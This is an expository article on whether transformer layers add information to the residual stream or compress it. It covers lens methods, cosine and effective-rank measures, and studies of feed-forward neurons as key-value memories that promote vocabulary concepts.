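# Do transformer layers add information to the residual stream or compress it?

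## The residual stream and what adding, erasing and compressing mean

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds other vectors to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. This design suggests that information accumulates from the first layer to the last, and studies of trained models partly support that. But they have also found components that cancel what earlier components added, and stretches of layers across which the vectors for different words grow more alike. Whether these findings conflict depends on what "adding" and "compressing" mean.

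### Tokens, layers and the stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector from an embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each vocabulary entry, and then carries one vector per token position through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this vector in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with layers exchanging information only by reading from it (multiplying it by a weight matrix) and writing to it (adding a vector). The vector has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

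A layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Attention moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes a weighted average of transformed vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights it computes from the vectors themselves. The feed-forward sublayer (FFN or MLP) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are its neurons.

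Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, two families of openly available models:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l, \qquad a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l, \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, and the updates $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the vectors that the two sublayers add. "Norm" stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies learned weights. Most recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Engineers call this design pre-norm because normalisation comes before each sublayer.

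Normalisation applies only to the copy of the stream that goes into the sublayer, and the sublayer's output is added to the unnormalised stream. With RMSNorm, doubling the stream changes neither the sublayer's input nor its output, so the output is half as large relative to the stream and changes its direction less.

Substituting the equations into one another from the first layer to the last gives the final state as a plain sum of the embedding $h_0$ and all the updates:

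$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

To predict the next token, the model normalises $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by an output embedding matrix $W_U$. The product contains one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The final normalisation is not linear, because its divisor depends on the whole stream. For any one input, however, the divisor is just a number $s$. If one holds $s$ fixed and folds the learned weights into the matrix (call the result $W$), the scores split in the same way as the stream, apart from a constant:

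$$\mathrm{logits} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(W h_0 + \sum_{l} (W a_l + W m_l)\Big)$$

Every update thus contributes its own share to the score of every token. Direct logit attribution measures this share by crediting a component with the change in scores that its update would cause if it reached the output unchanged. Holding $s$ fixed is a simplification, because a component that writes a very large vector raises $s$ and so shrinks every other component's share, even if the large vector favours no token.

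Some recent models depart from these equations. *mHC* (2025) describes the plain residual connection as a fundamental element of large language models that has kept its original form for a decade, and develops a way to widen it into several parallel streams. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a version of this with four streams per token. The model mixes the streams with weights that depend on the token, so the simple sum no longer describes any single stream.

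### Reading the stream through the vocabulary

The scores come from multiplying the last state by $W_U$, so a researcher can multiply an earlier state by the same matrix and see which tokens score highest. This is called vocabulary projection, or more commonly the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the predictions from successive layers converge fairly steadily on the final answer. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the projection from states to the model's weights. They point out that it assumes a linear output stage, which GPT models have. The older model BERT puts a small nonlinear network before its output matrix.

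Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as a function of the current state plus the sum of all later updates, and show that the logit lens sets that sum to zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because the later updates may be far from zero on average, and a model can come to depend on their average as a constant correction. The logit lens also suffers from what they call representational drift. The same feature may lie along different directions at different depths, so a matrix fitted to the last layer decodes the early ones incorrectly. The problem is worse because a few dimensions have extreme variance in some layers but not in others.

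The resulting errors are large. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token under the logit lens was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction at most layers differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a linear map and an offset to the state before decoding it. Both are learned separately for each layer, with the final prediction as the training target.

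The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied both lenses to text from Wikipedia. Under the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B came from the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Under the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers. To check whether the tuned lens was simply favouring common words, the researchers retrained it with the weight of the token "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. But a learned map such as the tuned lens does best by predicting the average distribution when it receives little information about the context, so the frequent words may reflect a lack of that information in the early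 state as much as any prediction by the model.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the tokens decoded by any projection show at most what information can be recovered from a state, which may not be information that the model uses. If a token's projected score falls between layer 10 and layer 11, layer 11 may have erased information, or it may have re-encoded the same information along a direction that $W_U$ does not pick up.

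### What the sum leaves open

The formula for $h_L$ is a sum, but its terms are not independent contributions, since each depends nonlinearly on all the earlier ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note hosted at Columbia University, considers what happens if one adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some middle layer. In a linear system, the final state would shift by $v$ or by some simple function of it. In a transformer, every later sublayer receives a different input and returns a different update because of the feed-forward nonlinearity and the normalisation, and attention may retrieve different information from other positions.

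The note also argues that being a weighted sum of layer outputs is nothing special, because the last state of a network without residual connections is one too, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the rest. This works as an argument against linearity, but it leaves out a difference that matters here. In a transformer, an early layer's output keeps weight one in the sum to the end, whereas without residual connections it drops out at the next layer. Elhage and colleagues wrote that information persists in the stream "unless another layer actively deletes it", and they suspected that some neurons and heads delete information to free up space.

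*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, shows that a feed-forward sublayer can always erase the stream it adds to. The construction uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so any number $x$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For each stream dimension, two extra neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and output weights of $-1$ and $+1$ combine them into $-x$. The residual connection adds this to $x$, leaving zero, and the remaining neurons write the replacement. Feed-forward sublayers typically have four neurons per stream dimension, so erasing the whole stream this way would use half of them.

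The construction leaves out normalisation. In a pre-norm model, the sublayer receives the stream's direction but not its length, so it could cancel the stream exactly only if it could recover the length some other way. The result also shows only that such weights are possible, not that training produces them. Still, it shows that a layer can completely replace the stream by adding to it, so the use of addition does not by itself show that information accumulates.

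A write can also lose its effect without any later layer opposing it. Suppose an early layer writes (4, 0, 0) and later layers add (0, 40, 0). The 4 is still there, but after normalisation it makes up about a tenth of the vector's length. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that added a small vector, a tenth of the stream's typical length, at 10% of positions and scored how well the write kept its own direction. Writes made before layer two scored 0.11, and writes made before layer eleven scored between 0.33 and 0.81. Some of that loss probably comes from later layers reacting to the write, not just from dilution.

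### Four questions about an update

Asking whether a layer adds information combines several questions that need different measurements: whether the update writes along a new direction, whether it strengthens a direction already present (reinforcement), whether it shrinks or cancels one (erasure), and whether the representations of different tokens or inputs vary less afterwards (compression).

If the residual stream is (4, 0, 0), adding (0, 2, 0) gives (4, 2, 0), which adds something new in the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. Adding (2, 0, 0) gives (6, 0, 0), which is reinforcement, and adding (−4, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 0), which is erasure. Researchers usually distinguish these cases by cosine similarity, the dot product of the update and the stream divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0 for the new direction, 1 for the reinforcement and −1 for the erasure, and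 Csordás and colleagues interpret it this way when they compare layers.

The cosine ignores size, however. An update of (−1, 0, 0) also scores −1, though it removes only a quarter of what was there. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, keep the size by splitting each update $\Delta$ into a part parallel to the stream $z$ and a part perpendicular to it:

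$$z + \Delta = (1 + \alpha)\,z + \Delta_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

A positive $\alpha$ reinforces the old direction. A value between 0 and −1 shrinks it, −1 removes it, and a value below −1 reverses its sign. Anything new is in $\Delta_\perp$.

Trained models depend on both parts, but more on the perpendicular one. When He and colleagues deleted the perpendicular part of the attention updates in all layers of Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by tens of thousands of points. Doing the same to the feed-forward updates raised it by millions. Rescaling the parallel part did far less damage, although the model still broke down quickly when the scaling factor for the feed-forward sublayers left the range from 0 to 1. Their summary ratio of parallel to perpendicular uses the absolute value of $\alpha$, so a high ratio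 can come from reinforcement or from erasure.

Real updates often do several things at once. Adding (−2, 2, 0) to (4, 0, 0) gives (2, 2, 0), which halves the old entry and writes a new one of equal size, yet the update's cosine of −0.71 with the original vector looks like fairly strong erasure. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that when a model combines erasing with writing, the cosine does not reveal the new feature. They add that models probably store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), which makes the cosine an even less reliable measure of erasure.

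A related problem arises even without overlap, because the stream is a sum of many writes. Suppose the stream is (4, 3, 0), the sum of two earlier writes, (4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The update (3, −4, 0) has a cosine of 0 with this stream, so it counts as a new direction, but it strengthens the first write by three quarters and more than cancels the second. Anyone claiming erasure therefore has to say whether the update opposes the whole stream or a particular earlier write.

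Compression is a property of a set of vectors, so it can't be identified from a single update. For example, if two tokens have streams (4, 1) and (4, −1), and a layer adds (0, −1) to the first and (0, 1) to the second, both become (4, 0). These additions erase the difference between the tokens. No feed-forward sublayer can separate them again; only attention could, by bringing in information from other positions. Yet the cosine between each update and its own stream is only mildly negative, at −0.24.

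The table compares this merger with two other pairs of additions. Its last column, effective rank, estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix whose rows are the vectors, divided by the sum of all its singular values. The effective rank is 1 when all the vectors lie on one line through the origin.

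| Added to the two tokens | Result | Distance apart | Cosine between tokens | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | 2 | 0.88 | 1.65 |
| (0, −1) and (0, 1) | (4, 0) and (4, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (96, 0) to both | (100, 1) and (100, −1) | 2 | 0.9998 | 1.06 |
| (−4, 0) to both | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Only the merger destroys the distinction between the tokens. Adding a large shared vector leaves them as far apart as before, but the cosine and the effective rank both indicate a near collapse. Matrix-based entropy, a common measure in studies of depth, also falls when a few directions dominate. Removing the shared part is erasure for each token (the update has a cosine of −0.97 with the token's own stream). The two tokens then point in opposite directions, but the effective rank still drops to 1. Because these measures can indicate compression even when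 the tokens remain distinct, a finding of compression is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, formalize a similar distinction. In their framework, an update can raise or lower the effective rank, add or remove directions that the set of vectors spans, or rearrange what is already there. Across 15 models that process images and text, they scored each sublayer on "innovation", which combines the change in effective rank with the share of the result lying outside the old directions. Feed-forward sublayers averaged 0.21 and attention averaged 0.06, which is about the size of the effect they treat as background. They conclude that feed-forward sublayers introduce new directions while attention mostly rearranges existing ones. The score is a crude measure for that conclusion because it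 uses the absolute change in effective rank, so a decrease counts as much as an increase. Merging the two tokens above would score about 0.32, although it writes nothing new and erases the only difference between them.

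## Feed-forward updates that promote concepts (2021–2022)

Feed-forward sublayers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer. Much of the early evidence that layers add information comes from two studies of what these sublayers write. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (preprint 2020, conference paper 2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues found that individual neurons respond to recognisable patterns in the text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found that many neurons write vectors that favour groups of related words. They concluded that neurons push tokens to the top of the model's ranking, and that a top token usually loses its place because another token overtakes it.

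### Neurons as keys and values

In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues called a neuron's weights in the first feed-forward matrix a key and its weights in the second a value, by analogy with a memory in which a key retrieves a stored item. If one leaves out a constant bias, the update is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the sublayer's input, $f$ is the nonlinear function, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value vectors of neuron $i$. The coefficient $m_i$ sets how much of $v_i$ the neuron writes. Earlier memory networks applied a softmax to the match scores, so the coefficients summed to one and a stronger match reduced the other coefficients. Feed-forward sublayers do not have this constraint, so hundreds of neurons can have large coefficients at once.

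The study used a 16-layer model, later nicknamed WikiLM, trained on Wikipedia articles. It has 247 million parameters and 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer. For each of ten random neurons per layer, the researchers collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, topics such as television shows and relations such as being part of a group became more common. Three out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and the researchers argued that random sentences would rarely meet it but did not test this.

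To see what the neurons write, they projected each value vector onto the vocabulary and compared the highest-scoring token with the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for only up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. For one neuron in layer 15, the highest-scoring token was "each", which was also the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that activated it most. So some upper-layer neurons do connect a pattern to its likely continuation. In the lower layers, the method itself may fail because of representational drift.

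Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the whole update's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. Adding the update to the stream usually left the stream's top-ranked token unchanged. When that token did change, the new one was rarely the update's own top-ranked token and more often a third token. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the sublayer might "veto" the stream's leading token, letting another strong candidate move up. If so, feed-forward sublayers would shape predictions largely by removing leading candidates.

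An update can also cause this kind of change without a veto. Suppose the stream gives three tokens scores of 10, 9 and 2, and the update adds 0, 2 and 5. The totals are 10, 11 and 7. The second token now has the highest score, although the update adds most to the third and does not lower the first. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires checking the score that the update gives the displaced token.

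### How a neuron changes token probabilities

The 2022 study did this by splitting each update into its neurons' separate contributions $m_i v_i$, which Geva and colleagues called sub-updates. Let $e_w$ be the output embedding of token $w$, so that the stream $x$ gives this token a score of $e_w \cdot x$. One sub-update raises the score by $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product:

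$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp\big(m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)\big)$$

Each sub-update therefore multiplies every token's unnormalised probability by a factor specific to that token, and the factors from all the neurons in a layer multiply together. The exponent in each factor is the product of a static score, $e_w \cdot v_i$, and a coefficient, $m_i$. The static score depends only on the weights, so a value vector's static scores rank the vocabulary in the same order for every input. The coefficient depends on the input and scales all of that vector's static scores equally.

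Suppose a neuron's coefficient is 3 and its value vector has a static score of 0.5 for "coffee", −0.1 for "Monday" and 0 for every other token. The factor is then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ for "coffee" and $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$ for "Monday". The table shows the effect on one possible starting distribution.

| Token | Probability before | Static score | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
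| coffee | 10% | 0.5 | 4.48 | 34.6% |
| Monday | 20% | −0.1 | 0.74 | 11.4% |
| all others | 70% | 0 | 1 | 54.0% |

The other tokens lose 16 percentage points because the probabilities must add up to 100%, even though the neuron does not change their scores. A token can therefore lose probability, or its place as the top prediction, without any sub-update lowering its score. For the same reason, the 2022 paper's rule that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it holds only relative to the scores of other tokens. A sub-update that added 1 to every token's score, for example, would not change any probability.

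The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies after a feed-forward update but WikiLM does not. To check whether this matters, Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's value vectors with and without normalisation. The two lists of 30 top tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with close to zero for random vectors. This supports the lists of top tokens, but it doesn't confirm the size of the factors. If the final normalisation divided the stream by 10, the factor for "coffee" would fall from 4.5 to about 1.16.

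### What the value vectors favour

Geva and colleagues then asked whether a value vector's top-ranked tokens have anything in common. They sampled ten value vectors per layer from WikiLM (160 in total) and the 12-layer version of GPT-2 (120), and listed the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens and classified them as semantic (mammals, for example), syntactic (past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM only, names. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Those for one WikiLM vector included adverbs such as "largely", "rapidly" and "effectively".

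People can find patterns in almost any list of words, so the students also judged random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They judged ten whole feed-forward updates per layer as well.

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | WikiLM | 12-layer GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole updates | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Whole updates, if stopwords and punctuation count as a concept | 39.4% | 46% |

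The difference between real and random vectors is larger than it appears in the first two rows. The students found no semantic or syntactic concepts in WikiLM's random vectors, so the 22.7% came from names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. The concepts also appeared at every depth, whereas the 2020 study found matches with the next token only in the upper layers. A value vector can favour food words in general without predicting which word comes next.

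Even so, almost two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues believe their figures are too low because the lists contained rare words and word fragments without context, and some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", required special knowledge. Annotating one vector took 8.5 minutes on average. These difficulties probably hid some concepts, though nobody knows how many.

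The results for whole updates matter more for what a layer adds, because the residual stream receives only the sum of the sub-updates. When stopwords were excluded, whole updates were no easier to interpret than random vectors. When stopwords were included, the share of top tokens that fitted a concept rose sharply, so many of the tokens an update promotes most are words like "the" and punctuation marks. In the last two layers of WikiLM, fewer than 4% of an update's top tokens fitted a concept, which Geva and colleagues attribute to a few extreme sub-updates that dominate the sum. The study therefore supports the claim that neurons write concepts much more strongly than the claim that a layer's total update expresses one.

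### Testing promotion against elimination

A token can become the top-scoring token because sub-updates raise its score (promotion), lower the scores of other tokens (elimination), or both. Geva and colleagues tested this in WikiLM and the larger 24-layer GPT-2, using 2,000 Wikipedia sentences absent from both models' training data. In each layer they examined the ten longest sub-updates, measured by $|m_i| \cdot \lVert v_i \rVert$.

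They compared saturation events with elimination events. In a saturation event, a feed-forward update moves the model's eventual prediction to the top of the ranking, where it stays through the last layer. In their example, "dog" rises from third place to first. An elimination event is the update that pushes a leading token furthest down the ranking, as when "cow" falls from first place to fifth. They analyzed 1,579 saturation events and 1,996 elimination events in GPT-2, and 1,184 and 1,909 in WikiLM. For each event, they recorded the highest, mean and lowest score that the ten sub-updates gave to the rising or falling token.

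| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token takes the lead for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, token takes the lead for good | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, token loses the lead | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Falling tokens have mean scores close to zero in both models. If updates removed leading tokens by pushing them down, these means should be clearly negative, especially since the researchers chose the steepest fall for each sentence, where direct suppression should be easiest to find. Rising tokens in GPT-2 received a mean score of 1.3 and a highest score of 8.5. Most likely, a few strong sub-updates lift the new leading token past the old one, whose own score hardly changes. This goes against the veto conjecture of 2020.

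The result is much clearer in GPT-2 than in WikiLM. WikiLM's rising tokens also had a mean score near zero, so the case for promotion there depends on the difference between a highest score of 1.2 and a lowest score of −0.8.

Even when the mean is near zero, individual neurons do push the leading token down, and others largely offset them. In GPT-2, the falling token's highest score was 4.0 and its lowest was −3.6, so typically at least one large sub-update opposed the leading token while another supported it. By the formula above, a score of −3.6 on its own would cut the token's unnormalised probability to less than 3% of its previous value.

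The ten sub-updates are also a small part of the layer, coming from 0.24% of its neurons and usually making up about 5% of the summed length of all sub-updates. For comparison, Geva and colleagues measured ten random sub-updates and found much smaller scores, between −0.2 and 0.2 in GPT-2. But small scores can add up over thousands of neurons. For rising tokens in GPT-2, the random sub-updates had a mean score of 0.01, which would come to roughly 40 points over 4,096 neurons, about three times the 13 points from the ten largest. For falling tokens, the paper gives the random mean only as below 0.01, which could also amount to many points over a whole layer. The experiment therefore shows how the largest sub-updates behave, but not whether the whole layer follows the same pattern.

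### When predictions settle, and the exceptions in the last layers

In most layers of both models, the ten largest sub-updates gave the leading token a mean score of zero or above. In the last layers (23 and 24 of GPT-2, and 14 to 16 of WikiLM), however, the lowest scores became strongly negative, so some of the largest sub-updates were pushing the leading token down rather than promoting it.

To find the source of these scores, Geva and colleagues sorted each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. A few clusters, containing only 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors and 1.1% of WikiLM's, accounted for the extreme scores. Some of these vectors were in the upper layers and favoured unlikely tokens, such as rare words, while others occurred at all depths and favoured very common tokens. Both types were active mostly when the input had no more than three tokens or when the next token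 was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors favouring unlikely tokens leave the top of the ranking unchanged. Raising the scores of thousands of rare words that start far behind will not usually change the top token, but it can make the model less confident, as can lowering the top token's own score. A test that measures only changes in rank would miss this kind of removal.

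Many predictions become final only in the last few layers. In a separate count on 10,000 examples, 34% of GPT-2's predictions became final in the last of its 24 layers, and 58% did so in the last three. In WikiLM, about a quarter were final after three of the 16 layers, while 15% became final only in the last. The promotion test excluded saturation events in the last layer, so it did not examine the layer where a large share of GPT-2's predictions become final.

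Layers after the first saturation event still change the distribution, even though the predicted token stays the same. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) extended the definition of saturation to lower ranks and found that models tend to fix their top tokens in order of rank, starting with the first. In one example, "toy" permanently took first place at layer 44, "ball" second at layer 45, and "ribbon" third at layer 46.

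### Interventions on value vectors

If value vectors promote concepts, increasing the coefficients of the right ones should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They searched the value vectors' vocabulary projections for coherent lists of harmless words, such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten vectors in under five minutes. They held the coefficients of these vectors at 3, which is high for this model, while the model wrote 20-token continuations.

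An automatic toxicity scorer, the Perspective API, rated 58.5% of the unmodified model's continuations as toxic. Turning up the ten neurons reduced the share to 30.8% but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3, meaning the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Banning a list of words reduced toxicity only to 46.9%. Self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words the model favours when primed to be toxic, reduced it to 37.2%, with a perplexity of 23.9.

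The choice of vectors mattered. When Geva and colleagues instead raised the coefficients of ten value vectors drawn at random from those whose top tokens the scorer had rated as harmless, toxicity fell only to 52.7%. So the vocabulary projections contained useful information about how these neurons affect the output, and promoting one group of words was enough to make another less likely. However, the intervention held the coefficients at an artificially high value, so it does not show how often the unmodified model works this way.

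Another experiment used sub-updates to decide when WikiLM could stop early. For each layer, the researchers recorded which clusters the ten largest sub-updates belonged to, both when the prediction had just settled and when it had not. On a new input, the model stopped once its active clusters looked more like those of a settled prediction. The early answer matched the full model's 94.1% of the time, and the model skipped an average of 3.2 of its 16 layers, or 20%.

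Simple classifiers trained on the stream or on whole updates did about as well, with 92.9% to 94.4% accuracy and savings of about 19%. The largest sub-updates evidently indicate whether the prediction has settled. Since the stream also indicates this, the experiment does not show that these sub-updates cause the prediction to settle.

### What promotion leaves open

Geva and colleagues measured how updates change the scores of tokens at or near the top of the ranking, not how they change the contents of the stream. Suppose the stream is (2, 1, 5). The first coordinate is the score of token A, the second is the score of token B, and the output matrix ignores the third, which holds information that later layers need, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. A layer adds (0, 2, −5), and the stream becomes (2, 3, 0). Token B has overtaken token A, whose score has not changed, so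 in terms of token scores the update only promotes. But the layer has also erased the information in the third coordinate, and the cosine between the update and the original stream is −0.78.

Feed-forward updates write a lot that has little to do with the final prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several 12-layer models of the same type as the smallest GPT-2, projected every update onto the vocabulary, and measured its angle to the model's final scores. For feed-forward updates, the angle stayed near 85° (cosine about 0.09) through most of the network, then fell to about 55° (cosine 0.57) over the last four layers. The eventual prediction ranked first from layer 9.2 onward on average, and at 39% of positions it ranked first for good only in the last layer. An update at nearly 90° may still favour tokens that the model does not finally choose, but the angle suggests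 that a test focused on the leading candidates covers a small part of what the earlier layers write.

Oskin's measurements support an additive account of the prediction itself. He compared the stream before and after the layers in which the answer forms, to test whether the model had only rotated existing information towards the output directions. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the stream grew 1.74 times longer, whereas a rotation would not change its length. The model therefore adds most of the answer as new content near the end, though it may also remove other content at the same time.

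The promotion test also does not show whether an update adds a new direction or reinforces one already in the residual stream, because token scores can rise in either case. Dar and colleagues found that a neuron's key and value tend to resemble each other when projected onto the vocabulary. A neuron that promotes the tokens it detects would be reinforcing an existing direction.

The models are a further limitation. WikiLM and GPT-2 are small by current standards, and their feed-forward sublayers have no gates. WikiLM uses ReLU, so its coefficients are never negative. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron can reverse its value vector only weakly. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and most other recent models use gated sublayers, in which each neuron has two keys and multiplies their responses:

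$$m_i = \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity and $g_i$ is the additional key, or gate. The gate determines whether the neuron fires, and the other key can make the coefficient strongly positive or negative. When the coefficient is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its value vector's ranking and demotes those at the top, so a list of top tokens describes only half of what the neuron does. Later studies found neurons in GPT-2 that suppress the current token, and neurons in gated models (depletion neurons) that write in the direction opposite to the one they detect. The promotion test was not designed to find either kind.

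### Vocabulary readings of neurons in newer models

Researchers still use vocabulary projection to interpret neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists projecting value vectors as a standard tool. In effect, it identifies representational drift as the main limitation. Newer studies have tested the method on gated models and relied less on human judgement of word lists.

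*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such readings predict what a neuron does to the output. A language model wrote a short description of each neuron from its highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The researchers then amplified the neuron while the model continued prompts such as "I think". Using only the description, a second language model had to identify which of three sets of texts had resulted. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The researchers tested 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and thousands of directions in other models. They obtained these directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a model's internal vectors into simpler parts.

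Descriptions based on vocabulary projection generally beat descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron. They did worse at predicting which texts activate it, as expected, since they are based on what the neuron writes. Scores for feed-forward sublayers reached a modest 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for directions in the residual stream, and the method was weaker in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward sublayers change the stream only gradually, which makes the effect of any one neuron hard to see.

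The inputs that activate neurons in newer models are also harder to interpret than the 2020 study implied. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues gave an annotator the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random neurons from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The annotator found a concept in eight neurons, a superficial pattern in six and nothing clear in the other 36. Sparse autoencoder directions were about as hard to interpret, with 35 of 50 uninterpretable. In 2020, annotators had found a pattern for every neuron in WikiLM. Part of the difference may come from the model, but the 2020 annotators also saw 25 texts per neuron and needed to find a pattern in only three of them.

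One reason for the poor results is that many neurons mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating them. When a weight vector expresses one clear concept, a few tokens get extreme scores and the rest stay near zero, so the scores have high kurtosis. ROTATE therefore searches for high-kurtosis directions that stay close to the neuron's original weights. After finding one, it hides that direction's top tokens and searches again, up to 50 times per vector. Avrahamy et al. call these directions vocabulary channels.

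They tested the channels on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, mostly on the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron fires. A language model described each channel and wrote texts that should activate the neuron if the description was right. Between 46% and 71% of the descriptions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% of random ones. They also tried a simpler method on 20 Gemma neurons, treating the top 50 tokens of the ordinary projection as one concept, the next 50 as another, and so on. Only 10% of its descriptions passed. In a second test, a judge tried to match each activating text to the right description out of five. The simpler method succeeded 4% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, while ROTATE reached 55% to 60% on the same layers.

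This is a harsher test than the 2022 annotation study. It examines what activates a neuron rather than what the neuron writes, and it uses tokens far down the list, whereas Geva and colleagues looked only at the top 30. It shows that a neuron's ordinary ranking is a poor guide to its full range of behaviour, because the channels consist mostly of tokens far from the top of that ranking. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens lay outside the neuron's own top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Tokens unrelated to the neuron would also have a median rank near the middle, so the case for the channels depends on the behavioural tests.

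Avrahamy and colleagues tested value vectors differently, by giving a vector to the model in place of a word and having the model write out what the vector contained. When they removed one channel from the vector, that channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made those same tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average. This suggests that a value vector in a gated model often promotes several separate concepts, which would help explain why a single label fits so few neurons.

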